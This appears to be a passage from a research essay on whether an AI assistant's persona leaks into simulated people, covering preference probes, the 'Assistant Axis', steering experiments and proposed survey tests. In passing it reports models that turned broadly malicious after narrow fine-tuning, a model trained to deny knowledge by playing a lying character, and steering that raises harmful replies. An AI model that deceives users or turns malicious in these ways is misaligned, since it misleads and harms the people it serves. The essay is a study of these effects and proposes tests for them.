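An experimenter can test whether preferences belong to the network or leak from the character by changing the character. A model playing someone with opposite tastes should still favour the old tasks if the preferences are the network's own, and should switch if they are the character's. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (Nguyen, 2026) proposes a version of this test that uses models trained to have distinct characters. But training also changes the network, so a preference that followed the new character might still be the network's own. Setting the character in the prompt avoids this problem because it doesn't change the weights.

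Telling leaking traits from favourable stories requires comparing opinions with chance events. In a story that suits the Assistant, the rain might hold off for a charity picnic, but there is no reason for a simulated farmer to share the Assistant's view of farm subsidies when nothing depends on his answer. Traits that leak into characters should affect the farmer's opinion but not the weather. A lean in survey answers therefore fits leakage better, while the coin flip, as a chance event, fits favourable stories at least as well. The two explanations would be much harder to tell apart if the Assistant's traits leaked into all text, including narration.

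*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence against the shoggoth view. The researchers had two open models choose between pairs of tasks, used the choices to score each task, and looked for a direction in the models' internal states that predicted the scores. In Gemma-3-27B, harmful tasks were 4.52 lower along this direction than matched harmless ones when the model answered as the Assistant, but 1.15 higher when the prompt gave it an evil persona. The direction therefore seems to represent what the current character prefers.

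If one fixed set of preferences underlay all the characters, it should have left a common trace across them. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of one, but their method could miss preferences that the network stores in another form. The direction they found by studying the Assistant also predicted the evil persona's choices only weakly (r = 0.24), although this was better than assuming the two have the same preferences (r = −0.15).

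### A tendency that needs no persona

A broad aversion to harmful content, which could already account for Claude's coin flips, is a simpler explanation than a persona. Training might install this aversion as a general tendency that doesn't come from any character. Marks and colleagues compare one such change to a content filter on everything a simulation produces. Such a filter could also make simulated respondents too reluctant to endorse violence or admit to prejudice, which would look like a lean on several topics.

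Nguyen's results are ambiguous in the same way, because every prompt paired a harmless task with a harmful one. The study repeated the coin flip on open models, using ten tasks of each kind and swapping the task order and the sides of the coin, for 400 prompts in total. The harmless outcome's share stayed near 50% in base models, but most post-trained models favoured the harmless task. In Qwen 2.5 14B, the share was about 83%.

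Nguyen also asked six models, as the Assistant, which task in each pair they preferred. The more strongly a model preferred the harmless task, the more its coin flip favoured that task, with correlations of 0.31 to 0.63. This connects the coin flip to the Assistant's own choices, but a filter that reacts more strongly to worse content would produce the same correlation.

Fine-tuning gives better evidence. Nguyen tested models that other researchers had trained on narrow sets of bad replies, such as risky financial advice. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmless outcome's share fell from 54% to about 43% after training on extreme sports and 42% after training on financial advice. If training had only switched off a filter, the share should have returned to 50%, not fallen below it. The users in this training data made harmless requests, so the model can't have learned from them to expect harmful requests.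 But Llama's original lean was small, and similar training only weakened Qwen's. A general tendency could also reverse without a persona if training on harmful replies makes harmful text of all kinds more likely.

The experimenter therefore needs traits unrelated to harm. One approach is to record how the Assistant answers questions about tidiness, religious belief, nightclubs and farm subsidies, and to predict that simulated respondents will deviate towards its answer on each. A harm filter should produce little or no deviation on most of these questions, whereas a persona should produce one wherever the Assistant's answer differs from the population's.

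Even then, developers might have trained each tendency separately. A more convincing test is to change one trait and see whether the others follow, as they would in a single character. Beckmann and Butlin describe a model that researchers trained to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, and named Hitler when asked whom it would invite to dinner. Both traits are malicious, so a general scale from good to bad could explain the change. The model that learned archaic bird names and then said the United States had 38 states is a better example, because neither answer is harmful.

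### How researchers find the Assistant Axis

Evidence from inside the model might show whether one mechanism affects many traits. *The Assistant Axis* describes a way to find a direction in a model's internal state that separates its default character from the roles it can play. The researchers used three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, and followed these steps for each:

1. They drew up 275 roles, such as consultant, jester and ghost, with five instructions for playing each one.
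2. They wrote 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work.
3. The model answered every question under every instruction, which gave 1,200 answers per role. It also answered the questions 1,200 times as itself.
4. A second model judged how fully each answer took on its role, and the researchers discarded the failures.
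5. They averaged the model's internal state over the words of the remaining answers, to get one list of numbers for each role and one for the default character.
6. They subtracted the average of the fully played roles from the default. The difference is the Assistant Axis.

When the researchers ran a principal component analysis on the roles alone, the main dimension of variation pointed in a similar direction (cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model), so the result is more than an arbitrary contrast. Evaluators and consultants were at one end, and ghosts and bards at the other. The roles' positions on this dimension correlated at more than 0.92 between any two models.

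To test the axis, the researchers steered the models by adding a multiple of it to the internal state at every token. Steering away from the Assistant made models more likely to take on a role completely. When Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it normally replied that Alibaba had developed it, but after steering it claimed to come from São Paulo. Stronger steering often produced mystical or theatrical prose. Steering towards the Assistant reduced harmful replies to prompts that assigned a harmful character. Without steering, those prompts produced harmful replies 65–89% of the time.

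The axis also affects models that have had no post-training. The researchers took it from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base versions. With this addition, the base models completed "My job is to" with more supportive professions, such as therapist, and fewer religious purposes, and completed "I would describe myself as" with more agreeable traits. A single shift therefore changed occupation, religion and temperament together, as one would expect from a shift between kinds of character. But the changes differed between the two models. Gemma also became less extraverted and less neurotic, while Llama became less open to experience.

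The axis is an average difference between two sets of answers, so it reflects not only persona but anything else that distinguishes them, such as writing style. A character's position on the axis also doesn't determine its values. Angels and demons were about equally far from the Assistant, but models that had played demons were more likely to answer a harmful question afterwards. The researchers leave to future work how such directions relate to a model's preferences and values.

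### Shifting the axis under a survey

These results suggest a direct test. The experimenter asks an open model to simulate a survey, steers it slightly away from the Assistant, and measures the keyed deviations again. If the Assistant's opinions cause the lean, the deviations on all topics should move right, and steering towards the Assistant should move them left.

A smaller average lean after steering away from the Assistant isn't enough to show that the lean came from the Assistant persona. This steering makes models better at playing roles, so the simulated answers might become more accurate for reasons unrelated to the Assistant's politics. The invented keyed deviations below show how the two explanations differ.

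| Topic | Before steering | Shared lean removed | All errors cut by two-thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taxes | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.04 |
| Immigration | +0.09 | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Policing | +0.06 | 0 | +0.02 |
| Religion | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
| Average | +0.06 | 0 | +0.02 |

Religion is the informative topic because the model already leans right on it. Removing a left-wing influence therefore makes the error on religion larger, while better role-play makes it smaller. The experimenter should include several topics like this, chosen from earlier data, on which the model deviates in the opposite direction from its overall lean.

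The test also needs a control that adds a random vector of the same length, since any disturbance might flatten the distribution of answers. The shifts should be small, because strong steering can replace the Assistant with a theatrical character with its own opinions. A failure would also be ambiguous, because the axis might capture how the Assistant talks but not its political views.

No published study appears to have run this test, though two come fairly close. *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) examines models that play the user in a conversation. The researchers found a direction for the user's role that pointed away from 20 Assistant-like traits, such as "helpful" and "explanatory". Steering along it raised the simulated users' disengagement rate from 48% to 67%, which suggests that the Assistant's helpfulness had made them too patient.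 Steering barely improved predictions of when a user would disengage, at most 5.9% of which were exactly right, and strong steering overshot. The result supports the idea that the Assistant's traits leak into a simulated person, but it concerns conversational behaviour, not opinions on different topics.

*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) found that adding a single direction for altruism made a model more generous in three economic games. However, all three games involve giving money to someone else, so they are more like three questions on one topic than questions about taxes, immigration and policing. Steering away from altruism had weaker and less consistent effects. The same could happen in a survey experiment, so researchers should steer in both directions rather than assume the effects are symmetrical.

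### Whose words the persona affects

Beckmann and Butlin call the Assistant a privileged persona, which could mean either that it is stable or that it is dominant. It is stable if the model keeps to the same character whenever it writes as the Assistant. Stability is enough to explain why a chatbot gives similar opinions in different conversations, but it would not make the villain in a novel too polite. That would require the Assistant to be dominant, meaning that its traits also affect what the model writes as users, fictional characters and everyone else.

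Simulated surveys fall between these cases, because the Assistant usually plays the respondents in its own turn. A lean in their answers could come from a persona that affects only that turn. To test for dominance, the experimenter could place the answers outside the Assistant's turn, for example by having the model continue a user's message in which a farmer fills in the survey. A lean that appears both inside and outside the Assistant's turn would be better evidence that the persona affects all text.

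The coin-flip experiment already tests the user's turn, but only for chance events and mostly for harmful tasks. Nguyen found that post-training doesn't always produce a lean away from 50% there. The lean appeared in OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct when developers trained the model on preferred and rejected chat replies. The related Think model, whose preference data compared reasoning on problems, stayed near 50% at every stage. Nguyen did not test whether the lean persists when the coin flip and the tasks belong to other people. That test would show whether the lean depends on the conversation between user and Assistant.

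Informal trials with two open models, using a few prompts and no systematic scoring, suggest that the Assistant persona's dominance varies. Qwen 3 32B could continue a user's message in simplified English or a childlike voice, with perhaps a slight drift towards the Assistant's style. It also continued a user's dangerous plan more readily than it would have as the Assistant. The clearest trace of the Assistant was that the simulated user sometimes reasoned aloud, with phrases such as "Hmm", as Qwen does before it answers. Gemma 4 31B often failed to write as a user at all, and either repeated one word endlessly or switched to an Assistant's reply.

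These are impressions from a few examples, but they show why a persona test has to examine content. A model playing a farmer may write like a chatbot and still give a farmer's opinions. A model that can no longer write as anyone else might give mostly invalid answers, which would not show up as a keyed deviation.

### Why a failed test does not exclude a persona

A persona can be real and still lean differently in different contexts, just as a person can be more candid with friends than with strangers without a change in character. The test assumes that the factor λ(c), which measures how much a context lets the trait show, is reasonably large in most of the contexts tested. If it is near zero in many of them, the average lean will be small even when the persona strongly affects the rest.

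Language is one likely cause. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the Assistant Axis from Qwen3-32B separately in 31 languages. The cosine between the English axis and the others ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili, averaging 0.743. Two separate English extractions agreed at 0.969 and two Swahili ones at 0.886, so noise is unlikely to explain most of the gap. Languages with more text on the web tended to have axes closer to the English one. Chinese was an exception, at 0.621, despite being the language of Qwen's developers.

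The model's default state in the other 30 languages was also further from the helpful end of the English axis, especially in languages with little web text. A lean that is clear in English could therefore be weaker in Swahili, or point in a somewhat different direction, even if it was not caused by English wording. How much these internal differences affect behaviour is uncertain. When Yoo and colleagues steered the model away from the Assistant, using a language's own axis instead of the English one raised the rate of harmful help by only 2.1 percentage points. They did not measure opinions, and no person checked the translations.

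According to *The Assistant Axis*, the conversation also affects how close a model stays to its default character. Models stayed close while helping with code but drifted away in conversations about emotional problems or the nature of AI. The user's latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis. A survey prompt that opens with a respondent's troubled life story might therefore weaken the Assistant's influence in a way that a list of demographic facts does not.

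A model can also have more than one persona. Beckmann and Butlin count the evil character produced by narrow fine-tuning as a second one, because researchers can recognise the same profile of behaviour in new contexts. Marks and colleagues give the example of a model trained to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could play Alice, who knows the results and lies, or switch to Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. In the second case, no character is dishonest, and the denial comes from a simple mechanism that chooses between them.

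The persona test could miss a lean if the model switches between characters. Suppose one character leans left by 0.10 on every topic and answers in English, while another leans right by 0.10 and answers in Chinese. The overall average is zero, but within each language every deviation has the same sign. Separate results for each language would reveal the pattern. If the model switches by topic instead, with one character answering on taxes and the other on immigration, the deviations look exactly like idiosyncratic errors.

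These possibilities could make the persona account untestable, because a new persona or situation can explain any failed prediction. To prevent this, the experimenter needs a way to identify the active character without using the survey answers. The model's position on the Assistant Axis is one candidate. Before looking at the deviations, the experimenter could use that position to sort contexts by how strongly the Assistant seems to be present, and predict a larger lean where its presence is stronger. If a precise test found no lean even in the contexts closest to the Assistant, that would be good evidence that the Assistant lacks the proposed trait, or at least that the trait doesn't affect the simulated answers.
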